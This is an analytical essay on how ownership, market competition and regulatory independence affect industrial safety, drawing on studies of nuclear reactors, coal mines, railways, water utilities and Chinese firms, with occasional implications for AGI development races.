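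The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allows for a more modest state role, in which a cautious public project enters the race alongside private companies. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful, and Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea. The benefit depends on the project being designed for safety and staying committed to it, because a public project that put winning first would just add another competitor to the race.

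Even a developer with no rivals could have reasons to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for the benefits, indifference to the risk imposed on others, and the contest for the prize. A worldwide monopoly would end the contest, but the monopolist could still be impatient and could ignore harm to people who have no say in how it is run.

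## What happened to safety when owners or markets changed

Economic models can't establish how large these effects are, or which outweighs the others when several apply at once. Comparing one owner's plants with another's helps only a little, because the plants also differ in age, size and design. Better evidence comes from plants that changed owner, or began to face competition, while their equipment stayed much the same.

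There is little research on how privatisation affects health and safety. OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010) describes a review by Egan and colleagues, who looked for studies of these effects in any industry in any OECD country since 1945. They started with more than 13,000 titles, kept 11 studies, and concluded that much of the debate had taken place in "an empirical void".

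### Reactors that began to compete

In the late 1990s many American states began opening their electricity markets to competition. Utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers (Davis and Wolfram 2012, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*), which sold electricity at wholesale market prices instead of regulated ones. Some policymakers feared that these owners would ignore safety.

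*Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) describes the sellers as regulated, investor-owned utilities, so most of these sales moved a reactor from one private company to another rather than privatising it. The new owner, unlike the seller, had to compete. The sales therefore provide good evidence about market competition but very little about state ownership.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time at the reactors that utilities sold with the change at the reactors they kept:

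effect of sale = (sold after − sold before) − (kept after − kept before)

Suppose, hypothetically, that unsafe events fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others. About 0.3 of the 0.5 drop at the sold reactors would probably have happened anyway, which leaves 0.2 as the effect of the sale. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed safety equally at all reactors, such as a new federal rule, and any permanent difference between sold and unsold reactors. It works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

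Hausman's measures included fires, the regulator's more serious ("escalated") enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure, and initiating events, which are sudden, unplanned changes in a reactor's power, such as emergency shutdowns, that point to a malfunction. All of these fell at the sold reactors relative to the rest. Hausman calls the individual estimates "noisy" because unsafe events are rare, but the direction of the change was the same under several versions of the analysis. The reactors also produced more electricity after the sales, which might have been expected to bring more unsafe events. Davis and Wolfram put the increase at 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

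The likely explanation is that an idle reactor costs its owner a lot of money. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so in a competitive market nearly every hour of operation is profitable. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, a summary of Davis and Wolfram's research, puts the profit from one more hour at about $120,000. At that rate, a fault that closes a reactor for 30 days costs about $86 million, not counting repairs. A price-regulated utility could pass much of that loss on to its customers, but it could also pass on the cost of safety equipment, so theory alone doesn't show which kind of owner would take more care.

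Competition may not explain all of the improvement. Davis and Wolfram note that the industry consolidated at the same time, until the three largest companies controlled a third of American nuclear capacity. A company that runs many reactors can learn from each of them, and might have improved the plants it bought even if electricity prices had stayed regulated. Results from other countries also suggest caution. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) recorded private ownership and competitive markets separately for reactors in 38 countries, and found that restructuring brought large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada but modest gains or none elsewhere. Reliability is not the same as safety, but it is central to Hausman's explanation.

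*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) replicated research based on initiating events and corrected what Lei and Tsai considered problems of method and data. The estimated safety improvement from a sale became much smaller and less statistically significant. It also depended on data from 2008 and 2009. When they left out those two years, or used only data from before 2008, the effect was no longer significant in any version.

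Hausman responded to the issues Lei and Tsai raised in a short *Comment* (2019) in the same journal. The result's dependence on two years is still a good reason to doubt that competition made reactors much safer. The median sale took place in 2001, so better maintenance should have started to show well before 2008. But dropping years from a study of rare events makes any real effect harder to detect, so the lack of a significant result doesn't show that there was no effect. Lei and Tsai dispute the claimed improvement, but they do not report that the sold reactors became more dangerous, which was the original fear.

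The reassuring half of this result has conditions. Besides the problem of limited liability, Hausman points out that the financial penalty for unsafe operation depends on a regulator strong enough to shut a reactor down. An owner about to close a plant for good might also skip repairs, because it has few future profits to protect. Separately, *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later reported fewer safety events. This is some evidence that scrutiny matters, although it is a correlation.

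Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300* calls the presidential order on reforming the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a fundamental shift in how the government directs nuclear licensing and regulation. If the order makes the NRC slower to close a reactor whose safety is in doubt, results from the 2000s may no longer apply.

### Coal mines under stock-market owners

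Owners of American coal mines also compete, but *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) examines whether safety depends on their shares trading on a stock exchange. It follows 4,257 mines from 1985 to 2018. A mine could come under a listed owner when a listed company bought it or when its existing owner sold shares to the public.

They compared each mine with itself before and after such a change, which removes the effect of lasting differences in geology, natural ventilation and coal type. They also controlled for the year, county, parent company and federal inspection office, and most of their main estimates controlled for changes in output, staff and hours worked. Inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, so detection is less of a problem than in industries inspected only occasionally.

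Gilje and Wittry found no significant rise in total safety violations under listed owners after adjusting for the scale of operations. But violations that inspectors rated least likely to cause an accident rose by 57 per cent, while those rated more likely to cause one did not change significantly. Gilje and Wittry conclude that listed companies took more of the risks that would probably never lead to an accident, but were not generally reckless.

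Some did, however. Deaths rose by an estimated 0.097 per mine per year, more than four times the sample average of 0.022. When Gilje and Wittry counted only accidents that killed a single miner, the rise was 0.059, so a few disasters do not explain the increase. The mines also produced 13.2 per cent more coal per hour of work. The extra violations appeared in the third of mines whose productivity grew most over their lives. In those mines, the least likely kind of violation more than doubled.

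The direction of the effect on deaths is more convincing than its size. Without the controls for scale, the estimate is 0.096, and its p-value of 0.018 implies a 95 per cent range of very roughly 0.02 to 0.18. The central estimate is more than twice the average death rate at all listed companies' mines, which was 0.044 a year, so either the mines that changed hands were unusually dangerous or the estimate is too high. A handful of large deals accounted for many of the ownership changes, and only 68 of the 1,411 parent companies were ever listed. Gilje and Wittry found no sign that safety was already deteriorating in the two years before a change, but describe their results as correlations.

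Their data also show why it matters to follow the same mine over time. The coal industry usually measures safety by deaths per million tons. Dividing average deaths by average output gives about 0.022 at listed companies' mines and 0.047 at privately held ones. Ownership may not explain this gap, because the listed companies' mines were far larger and more productive to begin with.

Gilje and Wittry think a stock-market listing makes a mine more dangerous because shareholders find it hard to tell bad management from bad luck. When the price of coal falls, a family that owns a mine knows why profits are down, but the manager of a listed company may have to produce more coal to keep the job. All of the increase in violations and productivity came in years when coal prices were falling, which fits this explanation well.

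Local ties may matter too, since the effect appeared only at mines within about 105 miles of the parent company's headquarters, where private owners are most likely to know the miners and their families. When an inspection office moved at least 60 miles further from a mine, violations and productivity rose at listed companies' mines but not at private ones. Distant inspectors would, if anything, notice fewer violations, so the real increase in danger was probably larger.

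Gilje and Wittry also estimate that the extra coal brought in about $3.19 million a year for an average mine, and that a fatal accident reduced a listed company's market value by an average of $31.57 million. At that rate, 0.097 extra deaths a year would cost shareholders about $3.06 million, which doesn't include the loss to miners' families. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the estimate of deaths is so uncertain, and the first counts extra sales without all the costs of producing them. Still, the calculation is consistent with managers accepting danger up to the point where it stops being profitable.

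Disclosure seems to improve safety. Gilje and Wittry cite Christensen and colleagues, who found that mines became safer, but less productive, after Congress required companies that file with the American stock-market regulator to include mine safety records in their financial reports. If OpenAI and Anthropic go ahead with their listings, they might face more pressure to take risks that are unlikely to end in harm, but regulators would also have an opportunity to demand safety figures that investors would read.

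The reactor and coal results are compatible because safety failures affect production differently in the two industries. A serious fault at a reactor usually stops production, and an inspector can keep the plant closed. A mine can often break a rule for years without losing a day's output. The profit motive seems to make owners more careful when a hazard would halt production, and less careful when ignoring it speeds production up. An AI developer would have the reactor owner's incentive only if a dangerous incident forced it to withdraw its model.

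### Railways that left state hands

British and Japanese railways are a test of what happens to safety when a state industry is privatised. From April 1994 the British government broke up British Rail, the state operator, into about 100 organisations and privatised them. Railtrack took over the track and signals, while other companies ran the trains. Japan had privatised its national railway in 1987.

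The OECD's report, by the railway safety researcher Andrew Evans, lists several good reasons to expect trouble. Splitting track from trains could leave it unclear who was responsible for a hazard, and important information could get lost between companies. New operators might lack experience, and private ones might spend less on safety to raise their profits.

No part of the British network stayed with British Rail to serve as a comparison. Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, therefore compared the private railway with what British Rail might have achieved. Accidents per train-kilometre had been falling for decades, so he fitted a curve to the years from 1967 to 1993 and extended it to 2003:

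expected accidents in year t = a × train-kilometres × e^(bt)

Here *a* sets the general level of danger and *b*, which is negative, gives the yearly rate of improvement. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) reports the British results alongside a similar analysis for Japan.

| Accidents after privatisation | Earlier yearly trend | Expected | Observed | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
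| Britain, fatal collisions, derailments and overruns, 1994–2003 | −5.0% | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) |
| Britain, other fatal accidents, such as trains striking people, 1994–2003 | −3.6% | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) |
| Japan, all train accidents, 1987–2006 | −5.0% | 452 | 331 | −121 (70) |

Evans doesn't claim that privatisation made railways safer, but regards the figures as strong evidence that it did not make them more dangerous. That is fair for accidents to individuals in Britain, which were below the expected number by more than four standard errors. It is too strong for British train crashes alone, because with a standard error of 5.0 the data are compatible with anything from about 12 fewer crashes than expected to about 8 more.

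The method also can't separate privatisation from other changes made in the same years. According to the OECD's report, governments generally put substantially more resources into safety regulation when they restructured their railways. The British and Japanese results may therefore reflect the combined effect of private ownership and a stronger regulator.

American railways are a useful comparison because they were private throughout. In the 1960s, when the government still controlled their prices, many were so short of money that they let their track decay, and broken rails caused a sharp rise in derailments. Safety improved after Congress freed prices and strengthened the federal safety regulator. Evans reports the economist Ian Savage's view that better finances made investment possible and enforcement ensured that it happened.

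After privatisation, more people did die in British train collisions and derailments than the earlier trend predicted, because a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999. Access Magazine gives a much harsher comparison, with eight deaths from 1990 to 1997 and 38, mostly at Ladbroke Grove, in the first three years under private management. Evans sees no reason to blame privatisation for the severity of that crash, because chance largely determines how many people are aboard and how the carriages collide. The number of accidents is a steadier guide to how well a railway is run, although the public reasonably cares more about deaths.

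### Hatfield and the return of the track

On 17 October 2000 a rail broke under a train near Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. Evans counts it as one of nine fatal train accidents in ten years, and it contributed more than any other accident to Railtrack's collapse.

The company already knew the rail needed replacing. The Evatt Foundation, an Australian research body, says the work was due a month after the crash. Engineers would probably have done it much sooner if they and Railtrack had been able to agree on a time during the busy summer. Train companies had added a thousand services between 1997 and 1999, which probably made it harder to find a gap. Gerald Corbett, Railtrack's chief executive, later admitted that the role of engineers was too marginal and told members of Parliament that "there is a conflict between performance and safety".

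This looks very much like the loss of coordination that the OECD's report describes. A single organisation that owned the track, employed the engineers and ran the trains could have ordered a closure without negotiating with anybody, though it might still have delayed it to protect the timetable. *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (BBC News, 2007) reports that Evans estimated about 150 people were alive who would have died if the old trends had continued, while the railway writer Christian Wolmar thought the sell-off contributed to crashes. Both could be right, because breaking up British Rail may have helped cause the Hatfield crash even if other changes prevented more deaths elsewhere.

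Hatfield also complicates the argument that the prospect of a costly shutdown makes private owners careful. Railtrack had its whole business to lose from a crash, yet the cracked rail stayed in place. The threat of ruin can prevent a crash only if the people who decide when to close the line understand the danger and have the authority to act on it.

The crisis exposed serious weaknesses in Railtrack's maintenance and finances. In October 2001 the government put the company into administration, a form of insolvency. A month later, Pollitt and Smith (2001) argued in *The Restructuring and Privatisation of British Rail* that privatisation had nevertheless brought major savings in running costs and lower prices for passengers. Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over the track in 2002 and formally joined the public sector in 2014. Private companies continued to run most of the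 trains.

### Disasters too rare to count

The reactor sales can reveal little about the risk of a catastrophe, because severe accidents are so rare. Suppose utilities sold 50 reactors, researchers followed each for ten years, and the normal chance of a severe accident was 0.03 per cent per reactor per year. The expected number of accidents over the 500 reactor-years would be 0.15. If the new owners made the reactors ten times as dangerous, the expected number would rise to 1.5, but there would still be a 22 per cent chance of no accidents. Comparing these reactors with ones that utilities kept doesn't solve this problem, because those would most likely have no accidents either.

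Hausman acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe directly, and assumes that it rises and falls with events such as fires and emergency shutdowns. This is plausible when poor maintenance causes both. But Barnett and Wang found that airlines with more incidents did not have higher death rates, which is a reason not to take the link for granted. Emergency shutdowns are an especially awkward measure for a competitive owner, because the $120,000 an hour at stake is an incentive both to maintain a reactor well and to keep it running when the cautious choice would be to stop it.

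Railway data have the opposite difficulty, because the catastrophe did occur and nobody can say how often to expect another. A trend fitted to 71 fatal train accidents under British Rail can predict roughly how many crashes will follow, but not whether one of them will kill 31 people. If safety is measured by deaths, the assessment of ten years of private operation therefore depends on a single crash.

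Gilje and Wittry come closest to measuring rare dangers before they do harm, because inspectors recorded unlikely hazards whether or not anybody got hurt. But their data omit the worst recent American mining disaster, the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people. The regulator had listed the mine as a joint venture between Massey Energy and another company, and their sample excludes joint ventures. The sample contains fewer than 500 deaths, so this one explosion would have added about 6 per cent. Inspectors can also record only the hazards they know how to look for, and coal mining has had well over a century to learn what those are.

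## How regulators treat government bodies and politically connected firms

An inspector who finds a hazard still has to get the operator to fix it, which may be harder when the operator is another part of government. In 1977, the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal suggested that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". The evidence consisted almost entirely of case studies until Konisky and Teodoro compared American power plants, hospitals and water utilities to test the idea.

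### Why an agency might ignore a regulator

In Konisky and Teodoro's theory, an operator obeys a rule if obeying it costs less than breaking it:

cost of equipment + cost of raising the money < chance of a penalty × size of the penalty + lost business

The equipment costs everyone the same, but a private utility can usually pass the cost on to its customers, while the head of a city utility has to persuade elected politicians to raise charges, and voters may object. The city utility also loses less by breaking the rule, because it has no shareholders to alarm and its political allies may get the penalty cancelled. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, wanted to build the Tellico Dam despite the Endangered Species Act. It lost before regulators and in court, then won an exemption from Congress.

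Suppose pollution equipment costs $1 million and the fine for doing without it is $4 million. A private utility with a 30 per cent chance of being fined faces an expected fine of $1.2 million, so it buys the equipment. A city utility whose allies can halve that chance faces an expected fine of only $600,000, so it would put off the purchase even if raising the money caused no political trouble.

Regulators also have reasons to be lenient with other public bodies. A fine on a public hospital hurts the same public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and a regulator can't realistically threaten to close a city's only water supply. Konisky and Teodoro remark that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business. Federal agencies must still comply with environmental law to the same extent as anyone else, and the EPA can fine them, according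 to its *Enforcement at Federal Facilities*. A single national AGI project would probably be in the Navy's position, because no other developer could take over its work if a regulator shut it down.

### The compliance records

Konisky and Teodoro examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. The water utilities each served at least 10,000 people and together supplied about 250 million.

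The analysis of power plants and hospitals controlled for whether a facility was a major source of air pollution, its compliance the year before, and earlier inspections and penalties. The analysis of utilities controlled for earlier violations and penalties, the number of people served, and whether the water came from underground or from a wholesaler. Both also controlled for the state, the year, and the surrounding county's income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up.

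| Outcome | Government-owned facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance with the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely | Yes, narrowly |
| High-priority violation of the Clean Air Act | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for breaking the Clean Air Act | 1% less likely | No |
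| A fine for breaking the Clean Air Act | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for breaking drinking-water rules | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

A high-priority violation means that a facility has failed, often persistently, to meet the Act's central requirements, such as limits on emissions. Only about 5 per cent of the power plants and hospitals had one in a typical year, so "20 per cent more likely" means about one extra facility in every hundred. The 9 per cent figure is also a difference of about one in a hundred, from a base of 11 per cent, and its margin of error runs from almost nothing to about twice the estimate.

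The evidence that government bodies break more rules is therefore stronger than the evidence that regulators punish them less, since the only statistically significant difference in punishment is in fines. But the finding on rule-breaking may not apply widely. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air pollution analysis to every type of large facility that reports to the federal government, government-owned facilities still did slightly worse, but the difference was no longer significant. They put this down to the variety of facilities in the larger group.

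### Old equipment and tight budgets

Government-owned plants might break more rules because they are older. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) studied 116 pulp and paper mills from 1979 to 1990 and found that old mills and large ones complied less often with air pollution rules. Konisky and Teodoro's air pollution models don't control for a plant's age or fuel, so some of the gap could come from old boilers. Their water models control roughly for age by separating systems that first appeared in the federal database after 1981 from older ones, and the gap remains.

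Poverty is a less likely explanation, because the study controlled for local incomes, although a utility in a prosperous county can still be short of money. Old infrastructure and tight budgets may also result from public ownership. If voters resist higher bills, a city will keep its old pipes for longer. Controlling perfectly for age would then remove part of the effect the study set out to measure.

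A better test is to follow the same utilities through a change of owner. *Privatization and Quality* (Sorensen Montoya, 2024) tracked 49 municipal water systems in Illinois, Indiana, Missouri and Pennsylvania that private companies bought between 2001 and 2022. It compared them with municipal systems that stayed public, giving more weight to those most like the systems sold. After a sale, a system had about 1.4 fewer violations a year than it would otherwise have had. An index of regulated contaminants fell by 20 per cent, and one covering only those that pose an immediate threat to health fell by 30 per cent.

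The average system in the sample had only 1.17 violations a year, so if the estimate is right, the systems that changed hands must have started out worse than average. The improvement in water quality is more persuasive than the fall in violations, because it doesn't depend on how strictly a regulator treats each kind of owner. But the buyers were often large companies with more money and expertise than a small town, and state commissions controlled their prices. Private water systems also tend to charge more. The result is good evidence that a well-funded, regulated monopoly can run a water system better than a struggling municipality, but it provides little evidence of how companies behave when they are racing each other.

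In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky himself warned against treating the original study as a simple argument for privatisation. He pointed out that privatisation can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure.

Another study seems at first to contradict part of their result. Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, analysed more than 300,000 American water systems from 1988 to 2017, including campgrounds and restaurants with their own wells. Compared with private systems, government-owned systems had about one more contaminant violation a year for every 215 systems, but about one fewer monitoring or reporting violation a year for every 11 systems. Fu and colleagues suspect that some private owners skip tests deliberately, because failing to submit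 a sample is much cheaper than fixing contaminated water. Many private systems that missed a sample never submitted it later.

Most of the disagreement comes from the size of the systems studied. For systems that serve more than 50,000 people, Fu and colleagues' estimates imply that government-owned systems commit about 0.14 more monitoring violations a year than private ones. That is close to the 0.18 that Konisky and Teodoro found for utilities serving at least 10,000. Very small private systems seem to skip tests most. Only 184 of the systems above 50,000 people were private, though, so the estimate for large systems is imprecise.

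### From violations to accidents

None of these water and air pollution studies measured accidents. Some of the violations were missed paperwork, and even the serious ones mostly concerned pollution that plants release in normal operation. Violations could still be a warning sign of accidents if the same bad management causes both. Gray and Shadbegian found some evidence of this, because mills that broke water pollution or worker-safety rules were also less likely to comply with air pollution rules.

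Enforcement can prevent ordinary accidents. *Regulation Enforcement*, a study of mines, found that higher penalties did not improve safety when inspections stayed at their usual rate, but that accidents fell significantly when inspections also increased. However, enforcement can't remove a fault that no rule covers. Konisky and Teodoro's results are better evidence that public ownership weakens a regulator's control than that it makes a catastrophe more likely.

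### When enforcement works better on the government

Even the claim about the regulator's power is open to dispute. The University of Kansas's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises research by the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson on major facilities that discharge wastewater in six American states. Their data cover 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities from 1997 to 2016. Most of the government-owned facilities were municipal sewage works, and the other 441 included public hospitals and power plants.

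Government-owned facilities committed fewer violations after an enforcement action, while private facilities showed no significant change. Konisky and Teodoro's theory would suggest the reverse. The sewage works exceeded their discharge limits more often than private facilities, but they also faced enforcement more often and reported more diligently. The other government-owned facilities attracted less attention from regulators than private ones, as the theory predicts, yet they had fewer discharge violations.

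A city sewage works has to treat whatever comes down the drains, while a factory has more control over its waste, so comparing their violations is less fair than comparing those of two power plants. The difference in how facilities responded to punishment is more interesting. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that motives other than money may matter more to public managers. An official order might also help a manager persuade a reluctant council to provide funds. Jerch (2026), in *Municipal Governments Under the Clean Water Act*, found that local governments raised charges to residents threefold to pay for the treatment works that the law required. Politicians can evidently impose charges that voters may dislike when the law leaves little choice.

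Private companies may still respond to regulators. The sample had fewer than half as many private facilities as government-owned ones, which makes a real effect harder to detect. A review of earlier research for the EPA found that inspections and enforcement substantially improved later compliance, both at the facilities inspected or penalised and at others. The kind of punishment may also matter. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect in the industry they studied, and that an additional fine improved compliance more than an additional inspection. If regulators mostly sent private companies warnings and orders, that could explain a weak response.

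Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, propose several remedies besides privatisation, such as subsidies to help agencies comply and better incentives for regulators. These look more promising given the Kansas result, which suggests that public managers respond when a regulator acts.

### Companies with a former mayor on the payroll

A private company can also gain political allies by hiring them. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied companies listed on the Chinese stock market in dangerous industries such as mining, metals, chemicals and construction. They called a company connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held a government post of at least that rank. From 2008 to 2013, connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024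 at unconnected ones.

Part of that difference comes from the kind of work connected companies do. Construction, for example, is dangerous, and construction companies employ many former officials. When Fisman and Wang controlled for industry, province, size, profits and the state's ownership share, the gap shrank to about 0.05 deaths per 1,000 workers, but the death rate at connected companies was still two to three times as high as at other companies. Their 2013 draft had put the ratio at five, so it depends a good deal on the data and method.

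Fisman and Wang also compared death rates at the same company in years with and without a connected executive, much as Gilje and Wittry followed the same coal mines under different owners. They counted only executives who held top posts at the end of the previous year, and so had arrived before the deaths. The death rate was again about 0.05 higher with a connected executive. At companies whose status changed during the study, the rate was 0.039 without a connected executive and more than twice that with one.

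Fisman and Wang doubt that companies hire former mayors in preparation for more dangerous work, since investors would then expect accidents and react less to them. Connected companies' shares fell by over 8 per cent relative to other companies' in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident. Incompetence is also an unlikely explanation, because connected companies were more profitable. Differences in reporting don't seem to explain the result either, because accidents that killed three or more people, which are hard to hide, were more than three times as common at connected companies. These checks don't prove that the connections caused the deaths, but together they make the other explanations less plausible.

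The most likely cause is that inspectors left connected companies alone until somebody died. Among companies whose political connections changed, newspapers reported major safety violations in 4.6 per cent of the years with neither a death nor a connected executive. They reported none in the years with a connected executive but no death, although the numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference. In years with a fatal accident, the rate was about 16 per cent with or without a connected executive, so connections apparently gave no protection after a death.

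### Making safety count for promotion

Fisman and Wang explain the pattern with a simple model. A company that skimps on safety has a chance p of a fatal accident in each of two periods, and an accident in the first forces it to behave in the second. The chance of an accident at some point is p(2 − p). An accident costs the regulator D in lost career prospects, and inspecting the company costs a. If r is the chance that the company is skimping, an inspection is worthwhile when

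r × p(2 − p) × D > a

Suppose that p is 10 per cent, so the chance of an accident over both periods is 19 per cent, and that D is 100. If inspecting an ordinary company costs 5, the regulator will do it whenever the chance of skimping is above 26 per cent. If offending a former mayor raises the cost to 20, the regulator will never inspect, even when it is certain that the company is skimping. The connected company can therefore always skimp. If D doubles to 200, the regulator will inspect the connected company whenever the chance of skimping is above 53 per cent, while the threshold for the ordinary company falls only from 26 to 13 per cent. Raising the career penalty for accidents should therefore make the most difference at connected companies.

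After China's central government set each province a ceiling on accidental deaths in 2004, some provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which made the careers of safety regulators and other local officials depend on meeting safety targets. In provinces that introduced the rules during the study period, the death rate fell by 86 per cent at politically connected companies and 30 per cent at others. Death rates were falling everywhere in these years, so the difference between the two declines matters more than either figure alone. With the full set of controls, connected companies were hardly more dangerous than others where the rules applied.

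Fisman and Wang call these results suggestive, because provinces chose whether and when to adopt the rules. The rules also gave officials more reason to conceal deaths, and connected companies could probably get their help more easily. Connected companies continued to earn higher profits under the rules, which the model did not predict, and they paid fewer pollution fines than before. Fisman and Wang think the companies may have started using their connections to avoid environmental rules instead, in which case the new rules moved some of the harm elsewhere.

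These results held whether or not the state owned a large part of the company. So political protection is a separate danger from state ownership, and a privately competing developer can have such protection too.

### Splitting the promoter from the inspector

A government can change officials' incentives, or it can take responsibility for safety away from officials whose job is to increase output. The United States took the second approach with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting civilian reactors and keeping them safe. Critics argued that the commission's enthusiasm for reactors made it a weak regulator, and in 1974 Congress voted to abolish it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection the following January, while research and development went to a new agency that later became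 part of the Department of Energy.

An NRC official no longer had to make nuclear power succeed in order to do the job well. The split gave the American public an inspector with less reason to overlook a fault, though it did not guarantee good regulation, as the accident at Three Mile Island showed four years later. Japan made a similar separation only after the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

Fisman and Wang describe how China's Ministry of Coal Industry was responsible for both raising output and maintaining safety until 2001, when a new State Administration of Work Safety took over enforcement. From 2005 the agency reported directly to the State Council, China's cabinet. Its power was limited, however, because local safety boards continued to do most of the inspection, and these could depend on local officials whose own careers rested on economic growth. Workplace accidents still killed more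 than 83,000 people in 2009.

The American split also left the government's nuclear weapons plants outside the NRC's control. Congress gave this independent regulator authority over the reactors that utilities ran, but the agency that operated the weapons plants, where the state did its most secret and dangerous work, continued to oversee their safety. Konisky and Teodoro note that the environmental clean-up left by past government activities remains immense. A government AGI project with military uses could easily escape independent regulation in the same way.

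## China's coal mines under state and local ownership

China's coal inspectors long had reasons to put output ahead of safety. But mines with several kinds of owner operated under the same national laws, so coal seems to allow a direct comparison of state and private operators that reactors and railways do not.

*The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (Wright 2021, in *The China Quarterly*) is the fullest English-language account and gives official death rates for three groups of mines. From 1992 to 2002, large state mines, which were the big enterprises of the planned economy, had 1.11 deaths per million tons of coal. Local state mines, which belonged to lower levels of government such as counties, had 4.30. Township and village mines, which were mostly small and run by local collectives or private operators, had 9.57.

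The township and village mines were nearly nine times as deadly as the large state mines, but state ownership alone can't explain the gap. A government also owned the local state mines, and their death rate was almost four times that of the large state mines. Proportionally, their rate was closer to that of the township and village mines.

Size and machinery probably explain much of the difference. A large mine can spread the cost of ventilation and gas drainage over millions of tons, and its cutting machines keep many workers away from the coal face, where roofs collapse. An operator who expects to run a small pit for only a few years has little reason to pay for such equipment.

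Machinery can also lower deaths per ton without making each miner safer, because fewer miners are needed to dig the same amount of coal. Suppose two mines each dig a million tons a year. One has 500 miners and one death, and the other has 4,000 miners and eight deaths. The second mine has eight times as many deaths per ton, but the risk to each miner is 1 in 500 at both. The official per-ton rates therefore probably exaggerate how much safer a miner was in a large state mine.

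Ownership still mattered because it helped determine which mines got the machines. The state could finance mines that were too large for a village to fund.

### How much the closures explain

The government closed or merged many small mines. This can lower the national death rate even if no mine becomes safer, because more of the coal comes from mines that were already safer. The table applies Wright's rates to two invented sets of output shares.

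| Kind of mine | Deaths per million tons | Before closures: share of output and contribution | After closures: share of output and contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Township and village | 9.57 | 40%, adds 3.83 | 10%, adds 0.96 |
| Local state | 4.30 | 15%, adds 0.65 | 10%, adds 0.43 |
| Large state | 1.11 | 45%, adds 0.50 | 80%, adds 0.89 |
| National average | | about 5.0 | about 2.3 |

The average falls by more than half, although the danger in each kind of mine is the same as before.

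Coal-mining deaths actually fell much further, by over 95 per cent between the early 2000s and 2020, while output more than doubled. Wright estimates that closures and restructuring explain about half of the improvement. Fan Geng and Joseph Homer Saleh had already argued in *Challenging the Emerging Narrative* (2015) that the closure of small mines was getting too much credit.

Such an estimate is hard to pin down because it depends on which change is assumed to come first, as the invented shares show. China's actual rate averaged 0.093 deaths per million tons from 2017 to 2019. If closures first took the rate from 5.0 to 2.3, and better safety inside the mines then took it to 0.093, closures would account for 55 per cent of the total fall. If the death rate in every kind of mine first fell by 96 per cent, taking the average from 5.0 to 0.2, and the closures followed, they would account for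 only about 2 per cent. Both changes happened over the same years, so neither order is correct, and "about half" is near the top of the range in this example.

Closures can't explain the whole fall in the death rate. Even if large state mines had produced all of China's coal at their old death rate, the national rate would have been 1.11, about twelve times the rate in 2017–2019. The surviving mines must have become much safer per ton, partly because they dug more coal with fewer people.

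American mines had 0.019 deaths per million tons in 2017–2019, about a fifth of the Chinese rate. Much of that gap could come from the type of mine. Most American coal comes from open-cast mines, which have no roof to fall in and need few workers per ton, while most Chinese coal comes from underground. Comparing only underground mines would be fairer and would probably show a smaller gap. It would still be weak evidence about state and private ownership, because the two countries also differ in wealth, geology and inspection.

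### How the death ceilings worked

The closures removed dangerous mines, while the death ceilings were meant to change how officials dealt with the remaining mines, as well as roads, railways, factories and farms. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) describes how the programme operated.

In January 2004 the State Council decided that China's safety record should match those of other middle-income countries by 2020. It ordered provinces to report accidental deaths every quarter to the national work-safety regulator. The following month the regulator announced a national target of cutting accidental deaths by 2.5 per cent that year, and each province received its own ceilings for all accidental deaths and for deaths in particular industries, including coal. Separate ceilings covered accidents that killed at least three people and those that killed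 at least ten.

If deaths in a province exceeded its ceiling, its leaders' chances of promotion fell. In *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview with the American Economic Association, Raymond Fisman gives the example of a province allowed 1,300 deaths. Its leaders suffer no consequences at 1,300, but at 1,301 they probably won't be promoted again. The regulator published each province's deaths beside its ceilings, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed the figures.

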